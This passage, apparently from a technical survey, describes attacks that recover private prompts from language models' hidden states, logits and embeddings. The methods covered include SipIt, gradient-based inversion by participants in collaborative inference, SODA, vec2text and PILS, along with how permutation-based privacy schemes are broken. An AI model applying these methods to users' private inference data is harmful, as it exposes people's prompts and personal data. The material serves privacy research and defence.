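Individual components can map different vectors to the same output. LayerNorm, for example, subtracts the mean, so it gives the same output for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4). But prompts reach a layer as a finite set of isolated points, and two of them merge only if the layer happens to map both to the same output. If three prompts reach a layer that takes absolute values as 0.3, −1.2 and 2.5, they leave as 0.3, 1.2 and 2.5, which are still distinct.

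In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) works out the result separately for the last-token state at each layer. If a later state determines the prompt, it also determines every earlier state, because the prompt determines them all. An exact inverse from later to earlier states therefore exists, but only for states that come from prompts. The theorem gives no guarantee for arbitrary vectors or for patched or steered states.

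### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. They counted two states as colliding if the distance between them was below 10⁻⁶, and found no collisions at any layer. The closest pairs in four of the models were this far apart:

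| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Von Strauss found the same growth with depth in Llama and Qwen models and traced it largely to the states themselves getting longer. Relative to the average length of a state, the smallest distances stayed roughly constant across layers, so the growth doesn't by itself show that prompts are easier to tell apart in later layers.

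A hundred thousand prompts are a tiny sample, so Nikolaou and colleagues added a harder test. They took the ten prompts with the closest last-token states, appended every vocabulary token to each, and compared the resulting states, which gave more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma3-1B. They again found no collisions in either Gemma or GPT-2 Small. This test is especially relevant to SipIt, which must distinguish continuations of the same text.

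They also tested models with weights quantised to 4 or 8 bits to save memory. Quantisation caused no collisions. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 2.281 with 4-bit weights and 6.597 with 8-bit weights, against 1.274 at full precision. They write that quantisation more than doubles the smallest distance, but with 4-bit weights the increase was about 1.8-fold for Llama and 1.5-fold for Mistral. The full-precision figure for Llama also differs from the 0.620 in their other comparison. These discrepancies make the size of the increase less certain than the absence of collisions.

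### SipIt, or recovering one token at a time

SipIt uses the fact that the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, the true prompt is "a b", and the attacker has observed the states (1, 0) and (1, 3) at its two positions. The attacker has the model's weights and can compute the state that each candidate token would produce:

| Candidate | State at position 1 | State at position 2, after "a" |
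|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| b | (0, 1) | (1, 3) |
| c | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

At position 1, only "a" produces the observed state, so the first token is "a". The attacker then runs the model on "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" matches at position 2. The search takes at most six trials, or T × V for a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size V. Nikolaou and colleagues call this linear time, although each trial gets slower as the prefix grows because attention has more positions to process.

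The bound assumes that the attacker tries tokens in an arbitrary order, but SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, including some random token sequences, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered everything but took 3,890 seconds, about 139 times as long. HardPrompts, an earlier method for finding prompts by optimisation, took 6,133 seconds and recovered none. For prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, SipIt's time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last.

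Słowikowski and Majewski later ran the released code on 100 web-text prompts, also with GPT-2. It recovered all of them exactly, at 0.65 seconds per token.

The observed states may contain errors, such as added noise or rounding. SipIt still succeeds if the error at each position is smaller than half the smallest distance between candidate states there. In the example, the closest candidates at position 2 are b and c, which are 1.41 apart, so the search works for errors up to about 0.7. An observation of (1.3, 2.7) is 0.42 from b and 1.48 from c, so the search still picks b. An observation of (0.5, 2.5) is halfway between b and c, so it does not identify either.

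This condition covers the worst case, in which the error points directly toward another candidate. A random error in 4,096 dimensions has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, so an attacker who compares all the candidates and picks the nearest can often tolerate much more noise. But some gaps between candidates may be very small. *TIDE* (2026), a study of how models represent individual tokens, compared the hidden states of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on sentences that differed in one token. For the token pairs it reports, the states stayed close together through most of the network and separated only in the last few layers.

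To test larger models, Nikolaou and colleagues ran SipIt on 50 ten-token prompts with 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It recovered every token, taking 112 seconds per prompt for Mistral and 549 seconds for Llama. For each token, it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary, or roughly 60 candidates for Mistral and 270 for Llama, whose vocabulary is four times as large. Nikolaou and colleagues present this as evidence that SipIt tolerates noise from quantisation. The result supports that claim only if the search compared the quantised model's states with those of the full-precision model. If the search used the same quantised weights that produced the target states, quantisation added no mismatch for it to tolerate.

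### Recovery from the last state alone

SipIt needs the model's weights and the states at all positions. With only the last token's state, the attacker cannot confirm the first token before guessing the others, and so cannot search token by token. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that state to future work, although Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, describes SipIt as reconstructing the prompt from it.

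Information can be present without being easy to extract. The product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them takes an impractical amount of computation if the primes are large enough. Nobody has shown that inverting a last-token state is similarly hard. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that finding a prompt that achieves a given loss on a task is NP-hard, so no efficient method solves every case unless a widely believed conjecture is false. But this result concerns the worst case of a different problem, and an attacker only needs to recover ordinary text.

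Trained decoders have had partial success. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that passes a single last-token state to a second language model, which then writes the text. This method recovered about half the tokens in 16-token Wikipedia passages and a smaller share in longer ones. If these states are as distinct as the collision tests suggest, the decoder missed tokens that were recoverable in principle.

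Recovery is much easier for an attacker who has a list of likely prompts, because they can run each one through the model and compare its last-token state with the observed one. Bell tested this attack on Mistral-7B with a list of 500 text prefixes, after adding noise to the observed states. With three simple kinds of noise, the attacker identified the right prefix 93% to 95% of the time, although the noise severely distorted the model's predictions. An attacker can therefore use a last-token state to identify a prompt they already suspect, even if nobody can reconstruct an unfamiliar prompt from it.

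*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the injectivity argument from hidden states to a model's next-token probabilities. If the extension holds, these probabilities would also determine the prompt in exact arithmetic, but this does not provide an efficient way to find it.

### Finite precision and real training

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. At 16 bits per number, a Llama state of 4,096 numbers has 65,536 bits. Specifying a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible last-token states, and some of those prompts must share a state. Llama 3.1 accepts much longer prompts. Nearly all prompts of this length are gibberish, so the ones that share a state may not include any text a person would write. This limit does not apply to SipIt,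 which uses a separate 65,536-bit state for every token.

Some simple prompts come close to colliding at much shorter lengths. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove that repeating a prompt's last token once more changes the final state less and less as the prompt grows, if the influence of positional information fades with distance. For example, an attention head that averages a 0 followed by a run of ones outputs 0.99010 for 100 ones and 0.99020 for 101. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, both round to 0.98828.

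Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B by prompting it to count the 1s in a string. At around 50 digits, adding another 1 changed the final state by close to the limit of machine precision. The states converged more slowly when the digits varied. When the task was to copy a string of 1s, putting a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. These results are consistent with the theorem, since the states get arbitrarily close without becoming equal. The collision tests are weak evidence about such prompts, because random samples of ordinary text are unlikely to include them.

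Rounding the hidden states is also different from quantising the weights. A model with 4-bit weights still computes finely graded states, whereas rounding the states can make two nearby vectors identical. Von Strauss tested for such collisions on a sample drawn from 100,000 texts. Neither the original 16-bit states nor 8-bit versions produced any. With 4-bit states, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. These were a small fraction of the pairs, and the rounding was crude because it used a single scale for the whole layer, which one unusually large number could stretch.

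The assumptions about training are also idealised. Nikolaou and colleagues prove their result for plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that also tracks running averages of past gradients. Von Strauss extends the argument to smooth optimisers of this kind, again assuming exact real numbers. The extension excludes gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, and low-precision updates, both of which are common in training large models.

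Even without these techniques, a computer can store only finitely many parameter settings, and any finite set has measure zero, so the theorem cannot rule out collisions in a particular trained model. For deployed models, the evidence for injectivity is mainly the collision tests and SipIt's successful recoveries.

### Why injectivity does not give a linear or stable inverse

A map can be injective without having a linear inverse. Suppose three prompts have the earlier states 0, 1 and 2 and the later states 0, 1 and 4. A lookup table can recover the earlier states, but a formula of the form Ah + b, where h is the later state, cannot. Mapping 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 requires A = 1 and b = 0, but the formula then maps 4 to 4 instead of 2.

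SipIt avoids this problem because it never computes an inverse. It runs the model forwards on each candidate and compares the results, so its perfect recovery is not evidence that a matrix could do the same. A perfect fit to a small set of prompts is not good evidence either, because in 4,096 dimensions a matrix with an offset can generally match any targets for up to 4,097 prompts. Only a test on new prompts is informative.

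An injective map may also have an unstable inverse, meaning that a small error in the state leads to a large error in the recovered prompt. Von Strauss proves that if errors can point in any direction, a set of states is guaranteed to stay distinct only for errors up to half the smallest distance between them. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest sampled pair was 0.001 apart, so the limit is about 0.0005. Larger errors can cause mistakes but don't always.

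Von Strauss also divided the distance between two states by the number of tokens in which their prompts differ, and found that the lowest values of this ratio fell as prompts got longer. Much of the fall may come from the measure rather than from growing instability. Two unrelated prompts of 500 tokens differ at nearly every position, so the ratio shrinks with length even if the states stay equally far apart. The smallest distances stayed fairly stable relative to the norms of the states as prompts got longer.

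Bell's experiments with noise are more direct evidence. An inverter that used the full sequence of GPT-2 states recovered 94% of text prefixes exactly from clean states, but none after Bell added noise tuned to each coordinate of the state, with more noise added to coordinates that affected the model's predictions less. Noise that hides the prompt also tends to damage the model's predictions. Bell tested 1,536 Gaussian noise distributions against attackers who adapted to the noise, and none achieved both moderate privacy and moderate usefulness.

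## Inversion attacks that optimise a candidate input

An attacker who has a model's weights and observed hidden states can also recover the prompt by improving a guess. They run the guess through the model, compare its hidden states with the observed ones, and adjust the guess to reduce the difference. Most of these attacks adjust continuous vectors and convert them to tokens only at the end, whereas SipIt tests actual tokens throughout.

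The attacker may be helping to run the model. Petals, a system from Hugging Face and Yandex Research, lets people pool their graphics cards to run a model too large for any one of them. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how such systems divide the work. Each participant holds a block of consecutive layers, receives hidden states from the previous participant, and passes new ones to the next. The user runs the first block, so nobody else receives the text. But later participants see a hidden state for every token, and since the model is usually public, they also have the weights that produced those states. The attacker in this study does their share of the computation honestly, records the states and inverts them later. An outside auditor sees similar data but may not have the weights.

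All these attacks try to solve the same problem:

minimise d(h_l(x′), h_l(x)) over candidate inputs x′

Here x is the unknown prompt, h_l(x) is the set of observed states after layer l, and d is a distance measure, such as the squared difference. Tokens are discrete, so gradient descent cannot move gradually from one to another. The usual solution is to let the input embeddings take any value, minimise the distance by gradient descent, and pick the tokens whose embeddings are closest to the result.

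### Why optimising token weights stalls

Song and Raghunathan proposed an early version of this attack in 2020 for models that turn sentences into embeddings. The attack gives every vocabulary token a score at each position, converts the scores into weights with a softmax, and feeds the model the weighted average of the token embeddings. It adjusts the scores by gradient descent, then selects the highest-scoring token at each position.

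The method fails on large language models. When Dong and colleagues applied it to layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, the recovered texts shared no tokens with the prompts. Qu and colleagues recovered 0.4% of tokens from layer 4 of Llama-7B and none from layers 8 and 16.

Qu and colleagues blame the softmax. Write s_i for the weight of token i, e_i for its embedding, v for the weighted average, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to v. At a softmax temperature of 1, the gradient for the token's score is

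s_i (e_i − v) · g

If all 32,000 tokens of the Llama-2 vocabulary start with equal weight, every s_i is 1/32,000, so each score receives a tiny gradient. Qu and colleagues prove that if the embedding entries are random Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ, the absolute gradients over the whole vocabulary very probably sum to at most 4σ times the length of g. In practice σ is small. Dong and colleagues instead emphasise the size of the search and local minima, which are candidates that no small change improves. An attack on Llama-3 has to optimise about 128,000 scores for each prompt token.

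### Optimising the embeddings

Dong and colleagues propose two attacks that do not use token scores. Embedding Recovery, meant for early layers, starts with a vector of 4,096 zeros at each position. It optimises all the vectors together until the model's states match the observed ones. An optional penalty discourages vectors unlike real embeddings, because without it the vectors tended to grow too long. At each position, the attack then picks the token whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the optimised vector.

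Token Basis Selection, meant for deeper layers, represents each vector as a combination of 4,096 perpendicular directions and optimises the coefficients. The directions come from a singular value decomposition of the embedding matrix. The attack also passes each entry of the vector through (5/π) arctan, which keeps it between −2.5 and 2.5.

Dong and colleagues tested both attacks on the 32-layer Llama-2-7B, using 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens:

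| Layer | Attack | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embedding Recovery | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | Embedding Recovery | 6.1% | 87.9 |
| 8 | Token Basis Selection | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | Token Basis Selection | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | Token Basis Selection | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | Token Basis Selection | 4.0% | 56.0 |

Embedding Recovery still finds most tokens at layer 8 but rarely recovers a whole prompt. In one case, it turned "2/2/2017" into "två017". On a sample of 200 prompts at layer 16, its F1 was only 7.6.

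Dong and colleagues attribute this failure to exploding gradients. The gradient at the input is a product of derivatives from every layer, so it can grow exponentially with depth. For Embedding Recovery at layer 8, they measured gradients of around 10¹². A gradient near 1 would grow to that size if each of the eight layers multiplied it by about 32. With Token Basis Selection, gradients stayed about as large at deep layers as at shallow ones.

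Token Basis Selection may do better because it takes a different path through the space. The arctan stops the candidate from drifting far from realistic embeddings, and the optimiser, AdamW, scales each coordinate separately, so it takes different steps after a rotation. The change of basis can't explain the difference by itself, because both attacks optimise 4,096 numbers per token and rotating a gradient does not change its length. The arctan shrinks the gradient only where entries are already large.

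F1 is also lower at layer 16 than at layer 24, which would be unexpected if depth steadily destroyed information. At layer 16, the attack replaced many English words with Russian or Korean tokens. It stopped improving after about 20,000 steps at layer 16, but kept improving until about 30,000 at layer 24. Dong and colleagues suspect that the optimisation process is responsible, but have not found the cause.

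The attack also works on long prompts. It recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B with an F1 of 86.88. On the 25 longest prompts in each of four datasets, the best settings gave an average F1 of about 97 to 98 for medical text and 92 to 95 for programming problems, but the attack recovered none of the prompts exactly. High F1 is easier to reach on long texts because common words can match anywhere, but the word order was mostly right too. On the mental-health prompts, one setting scored 90 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share.

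Some errors were near misses. In one prompt, the attack returned "boyfriend" instead of "friend", though the correct token was the third-nearest embedding. The attack exactly recovered 64% of long prompts from one coding dataset using states from the middle of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, compared with 13% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. Dong and colleagues suspect that the constants Qwen adds inside its attention layers make its states easier to invert than Llama's, but they did not train a model to test this.

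### Checking candidate tokens with the model

An attacker can catch errors like "boyfriend" by running the likeliest tokens through the model and comparing their states with the observed one. Qu and colleagues combine this check with a penalty that keeps the optimised vectors close to real token embeddings. Write F for the layers before the attacker, A for the observed states, v_i for the candidate vector at position i, and e_t for the embedding of token t. The first stage minimises

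‖F(v) − A‖² + λ Σ_i min_t ‖v_i − e_t‖²

A one-dimensional example shows why the second term helps. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings 1 and 2, and the layers square their input. If the observed state is 4, the true token is 2. Without this penalty, gradient descent from −1 moves to −2, which also squares to 4, and the nearest token is then 1. With λ = 4, the penalty pulls the candidate right, and it ends at 2. The two tokens produce different states, but the continuous search can still fail because it also covers inputs that are not tokens.

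The second stage works through the positions from left to right. At each one, it takes the ten tokens nearest to the optimised vector and the ten that a smaller model, Llama-7B, predicts will come next. It runs all of them through the layers and keeps the token whose state is closest to the observed state.

Qu and colleagues tested the attack on 150 airline reviews and the 80-layer Llama-65B. The attacker was the last of four participants and had to invert 60 layers. This is the share of tokens they recovered with and without each part of the method:

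| Optimisation | Nearest embedding | Candidates checked with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 38.5% | 65.1% |
| With penalty | 54.9% | 88.4% |

The best earlier method tested, a trained decoder, recovered 22.8%. Depth made little difference to the full attack, which recovered 92.0% of tokens through 20 layers and 88.4% through 60. It did worse on names and other key terms, recovering 66% of them completely. In one review, the flight number "JP650" became "pp250" and the words around it were garbled, but most of the rest came back word for word. The attack can still recover later text after early mistakes like these because it picks the best available candidate at each position rather than requiring a perfect match.

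Qu and colleagues prove that checking the whole vocabulary at every position would recover the prompt perfectly, but they consider this too slow. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) makes the search practical by using a language model to rank the candidates. After "The cat sat on", for example, the attacker tries "the" long before "Istanbul". The attacker accepts the first token whose state is within a set distance of the observed one, or the closest token if none qualifies. This tolerance is necessary because the same computation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

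Ranking reduced the average number of trials from half the vocabulary to about 100 tokens per position, and a 50-token prompt took around two minutes. Thomas and colleagues tested six layers of each of two models on 1,000 web texts, truncated to at most 50 tokens. They recovered every text exactly from Gemma-2-2B. From Llama-3.1-8B, they recovered all texts up to layer 16 and 99.7% at layer 26. Most failures involved unexpected formatting characters or accidental repetitions such as "the price price was high". In these cases, the language model had ranked a wrong token early, and that token's state was close enough to the target to be accepted. Checking the whole vocabulary would have avoided these errors.

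These results help explain why Token Basis Selection gets worse with depth. At layer 24 of Llama-2, it recovered 27% of prompts exactly, while the ranked search recovered nearly all of its prompts at layer 26 of a newer Llama with the same number of layers. The models and texts differ, but the gap is so large that the decline is more likely due to the optimisation than to information lost in the deeper layers.

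### Detecting failed recoveries

Słowikowski and Majewski kept the continuous search but applied it to one position at a time. Their attack optimises a single vector to match the observed state at that position, given the tokens already recovered. It then tests the tokens nearest to that vector, closest first, and accepts the first one that reproduces the state. If none does, it accepts the nearest.

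On GPT-2 small, the attack recovered 66.9% of ten-token web texts exactly with up to 1,000 optimisation steps and 2,000 candidates per token. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but the extra steps also helped, since the attack recovered about 84% in a separate test with 2,000 steps and 2,000 candidates. Ten thousand tokens is a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so at that setting the attack depends heavily on search. In a direct comparison, it took 30.6 seconds per token, about 47 times as long as SipIt.

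Their more useful result is a way to detect wrong tokens without knowing the prompt. After choosing a token, the attacker runs it through the model and records the distance between the resulting hidden state and the observed one. For prompts recovered exactly, the running total of these distances stayed near 10⁻¹¹. A wrong token made the total jump, and later positions added to it because their states depended on the incorrect prefix. By the end of the prompt, the totals for successful and failed recoveries differed by about ten orders of magnitude.

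Dong and colleagues write that an attacker may be unable to check a result, because the original prompt is usually unavailable. However, an attacker with the weights and precise states can run text recovered by any method through the model and compare the resulting states with the observed ones. If no two prompts share the same states, a match identifies the original prompt. The test is harder with noisy states, because even the correct prompt won't match them exactly.

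### Attackers without the exact weights

A participant may know the public base model but not a user's private modifications. Qu and colleagues studied models modified with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights and adds a small correction to each weight matrix. Their attacker first recovers a prompt while assuming no corrections, then adjusts the corrections to fit the observed states better, and repeats this five times. On Guanaco-65B, a fine-tuned Llama, the attack recovered 85.4% of tokens, only three percentage points fewer than with full knowledge of the original Llama.

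In Dong and colleagues' black-box setting, the attacker may not know which model produced the hidden states. To find out, the attacker trains a separate autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on the hidden states of each public model they suspect. If one autoencoder reconstructs the target's states well, the target is probably a descendant of that model. This test identified descendants of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 almost perfectly.

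The attacker then fine-tunes a copy of the public model until its states resemble the target's, and runs Token Basis Selection on the copy. With Llama-3 as the public model, the attack reached an F1 of 43 on mental-health prompts sent to a medical version of Llama-3, and 31 on prompts sent to Llama-3.1. Without fine-tuning, the scores were 32 and 28. The copy's states and embeddings differ slightly from the target's, so the attack selects wrong tokens. Qu and colleagues' attack may work better because it checks candidates against the observed states and keeps correcting its copy of the model for each prompt, though the two studies also used different models and texts.

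If no model related to the target is known, Dong and colleagues train a translator, in which a small added network converts the hidden states into a form that T5, a standard encoder-decoder model, can take as input, and T5 generates the prompt. On short instructions like those in its training data, the translator recovered 61% of prompts exactly from Llama-3.1's middle layer, with an F1 of 97. It did much worse on unfamiliar material. A translator trained on general instructions produced no meaningful reconstructions of long coding prompts, and it sometimes left out whole sentences. Token Basis Selection makes stranger errors, such as putting foreign words in an English text, but it does not depend on training with similar prompts.

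### Recovery from outputs alone

Someone who sees only the model's output has much less information, even if they know the weights. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) developed SODA, an attack for this situation, in *GPT, But Backwards*. It searches for an input that gives the same next-token probabilities as the original input, or the same output text if the probabilities are hidden.

SODA often recovers inputs using the softmax weighting that failed in the hidden-state attacks above, so small gradients do not always make an attack fail. It shrinks all the token scores by 10% at every step, regularly clears the optimiser's memory of past gradients, and restarts from random scores if the search gets stuck. It also tests the highest-scoring tokens after every step. On TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, SODA recovered 79.5% of random inputs of one to ten tokens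 from the full set of logits for one output token. Without the shrinking step, it recovered 20.0%.

Length was the main obstacle. SODA recovered all the inputs of up to three tokens but only 13.6% of those with ten. The amount of output also mattered. For inputs of one to three tokens, with at most 1,000 optimisation steps, Skapars and colleagues recovered these shares exactly:

| Logits seen for each output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
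|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Highest only | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
| Ten highest | 34.7% | 86.2% | 89.3% |
| All 50,257 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

The full set of logits is a linear function of the final state at the last position, and it generally determines that state because there are far more logits than entries in the state. An attacker with all the logits therefore knows about as much as one with only that state. Neither has the states at earlier positions, so neither can search token by token.

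This makes a large difference. On GPT-2 small, SODA recovered 0.2% of random ten-token inputs, while Słowikowski and Majewski recovered 97.5% of ten-token web texts using the states at every position. Natural text is somewhat easier to recover than random tokens, but not by enough to explain this gap. On TinyStories-33M, SODA recovered 87.6% of Reddit comments and 79.5% of random inputs. When Skapars and colleagues gave Qu and colleagues' attack only the logits, it recovered 19.7% of the random inputs on the same model.

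SODA rarely recovers longer inputs. Skapars and colleagues tried it on 5,000 texts of 15 to 24 tokens containing invented personal data. It did not recover any text completely and found less than 1% of the private tokens, although the tokens it found included parts of passwords and identity-card numbers. Whenever SODA found an input that reproduced the logits, that input was the original. An input that reproduces only the generated text is less certain to be the original, because many inputs can lead to the same words.

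### Defences and their cost

The simplest defences make the hidden states less precise or add noise to them, which can also make the model's answers worse. Dong and colleagues tested several of these defences against their trained translator, using the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. They measured the damage to the answers with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25%.

Storing the weights in 4 or 8 bits barely affected recovery. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries of the hidden states to zero, reduced the model's accuracy more than it reduced recovery. With 70% or more of the entries set to zero, MMLU accuracy fell close to guessing, but the recovered texts still had a semantic cosine similarity to the originals above 70 out of 100. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the input embeddings pushed MMLU accuracy below 40% and left recovery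 almost unchanged. Noise strong enough to stop the attack reduced the model to guessing.

Differential privacy adds random noise to limit how much anyone can learn about the input. Under a guarantee with parameter ε, changing the input can make any given observation at most e^ε times as likely, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. Dong and colleagues found that at ε = 5,000 the model lost little accuracy and the translator worked as well as before, which is unsurprising because a factor of e^5000 offers no meaningful protection. At lower values, which add more noise, the model became nearly useless before the translator stopped working. Token Basis Selection recovered nothing meaningful even at the highest ε they tried, so a defence that stops one attack may fail against another.

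Qu and colleagues had similar results when they altered the states passed between participants. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced token recovery only from 88.4% to 79.5% and raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how unnatural its text is, to 14.2. Recovery stayed high when they rounded the states to 8 bits. It fell sharply at 4 bits, but perplexity rose to 28.3.

Some privacy schemes shuffle the entries within each hidden state, and some also shuffle the token positions, on the assumption that an attacker cannot try every order. Thomas and colleagues get around the shuffling by sorting the entries of both the observed and the candidate state before comparing them. For example, (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) both become (1, 2, 3). If the positions are shuffled too, the attacker compares each candidate with every state not yet matched. Only the first token's state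 depends on a single token, so the attacker can start there and still recover the prompt from left to right. The attack recovered at least 97.6% of prompts exactly at every layer tested.

Adding noise to the shuffled states was more effective. The next table shows the best recovery at any layer of Gemma-2-2B, measured by ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A score of 1 means perfect recovery.

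| Change | Recovery, states in order | Recovery, entries and positions shuffled | Benchmark score relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Input noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101% |
| Input noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 6% |
| Random vector before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.19 | 103% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.89 | 0.73 | 98% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92% |

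Shuffling with a small amount of noise blocked this attack with no measurable loss of performance, though Thomas and colleagues caution that an improved attack might still succeed. The noise level also does not carry over to other models. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 left Gemma unharmed, but it badly damaged Llama-3 in Dong and colleagues' test.

Other defences prevent any single party from seeing a complete sequence of hidden states. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) proposes Cascade, a scheme that divides the token positions among several parties. A party with gaps in its sequence can't confirm each token before trying the next, and neither this attack nor earlier ones broke the scheme in the paper's tests. *Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scheme is orders of magnitude faster than existing schemes for private inference. Homomorphic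 encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, would hide the states completely, but Qu and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both consider it too slow for large models. Dong and colleagues recommend running the model inside secure hardware that its operator cannot inspect.

### Which steps are linear

Some steps in these attacks are linear. Token Basis Selection changes basis by multiplying by a fixed matrix, although the arctan that follows is not linear. The final lookup scales the token embeddings to equal length, multiplies the optimised vector by the resulting matrix to score every token, and picks the highest score. Neither step undoes any of the model's layers. The optimisation has already estimated the token's input embedding before the lookup begins.

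The attacker needs the full nonlinear model to produce that estimate. At every step, the attacker runs the current guess through all the layers up to l and measures the error. With a squared-distance loss, the gradient is twice the transposed Jacobian times the error. This is linear in the error, but the Jacobian depends on the guess, so each step uses a different matrix. Dong and colleagues typically ran 50,000 steps. The most accurate attacks also use the model to check candidate tokens. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, replacing this check with a simple lookup reduced recovery from 88.4% to 54.9%. As with SipIt, high recovery rates are therefore not evidence that a single fixed matrix could recover the input.

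## Trained decoders that turn activations into text

Optimisation attacks run a new search for every prompt. A trained decoder, such as Dong and colleagues' translator, learns in advance from many texts and their hidden states. It can then decode a new state quickly, without gradients from the original model.

Researchers train decoders to reproduce the source text, to find other texts with a similar activation, or to describe the activation. If a model has just read "milk from different mothers contained", the first kind of decoder should return those words. The second might return a sentence about bacteria in different mothers' guts, and the third might return a note that the text reports a scientific finding about mothers. An attacker usually wants the source text. Interpretability researchers want to know what the activation encodes, and similar texts or descriptions can help with that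 even if the original wording is lost.

### Reproducing the source text

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) attacks embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for use in search. The attacker can submit texts to the embedding model and see the resulting vectors, but doesn't have the weights. The method, vec2text, starts with a T5 model that takes the target vector e and generates a first guess at the text. The attacker embeds this guess to get a second vector ê. Another T5 model, the corrector, takes e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and generates a revised text. The attacker embeds the revision and repeats the correction step. A small network expands each of the three vectors into 16 vectors of the size T5 uses for words, so that T5 can take them as input.

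The attacker can also keep several revisions at each step and continue with those whose embeddings are closest to e, a procedure called beam search. On 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with the open model GTR-base, the results were:

| Procedure | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| First guess only | 67 | 0% |
| One correction | 80 | 0% |
| 50 corrections | 97 | 40.6% |
| 50 corrections with beam search | 99 | 92.0% |

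The first guess contains most of the right words, but vec2text needs the feedback loop to recover a text exactly. With an OpenAI embedding model, it recovered 60.9% of passages of up to 32 tokens exactly, but only 8.0% of passages averaging 81 tokens. On 32-token clinical notes, it recovered 89% of patients' full names and 26% of whole notes. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the embeddings lowered search quality by only 2% and cut the BLEU score of the recovered texts to 13% of the original, though the researchers recommend this defense only against naive attacks. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) applies the same loop to newer commercial embedding models.

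Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, applied a decoder to next-token probabilities instead. They had noticed that replacing one early word with a synonym still changes the probabilities many tokens later, mostly among unlikely tokens. Their decoder splits the 32,000 log-probabilities of Llama-2-7B into 42 groups and converts each group into an input vector for T5, which generates the prompt. It recovered 27% of prompts exactly from a single set of probabilities, with a token F1 of 78. Some services hide these probabilities but let users add a bias to any token's logit. An attacker can then search for the smallest bias that makes a token the most likely one, which gives the gap between its logit and the highest logit.

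A later method, PILS, uses the probabilities from many steps of the model's reply (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*). Because the logits are a linear function of the final hidden state, an attacker who measures log-probabilities relative to one reference token can keep about as many numbers per step as the state has entries without losing information. T5 takes one compressed vector per step as input and generates the prompt.

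With 64 steps, PILS recovered 51% of held-out instructions to Llama 2 Chat exactly, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. On programming prompts, a kind of text it wasn't trained on, it recovered 60%, compared with 17%. A version limited to one step recovered only 3% of the programming prompts, so the gain comes from the extra steps rather than the compression.

The extra steps help partly because models repeat their prompts. In one example, the word "afraid" became recoverable only after the model had written "fear". The scores therefore reflect information in the reply as well as in a hidden state. PILS did much worse on system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer places before a conversation, with a token F1 of 34 to 38 before further training. It also transferred poorly to other models. An inverter trained on Llama 2 Chat had an F1 of 38 on Mistral 7B, compared with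 61 for a method that uses only the text of the replies. Nazir and colleagues suspect that the inverter had learned features specific to Llama 2 Chat. Although PILS compresses its input linearly, it uses T5 for the inversion.

### Rep2Text and the last token's state

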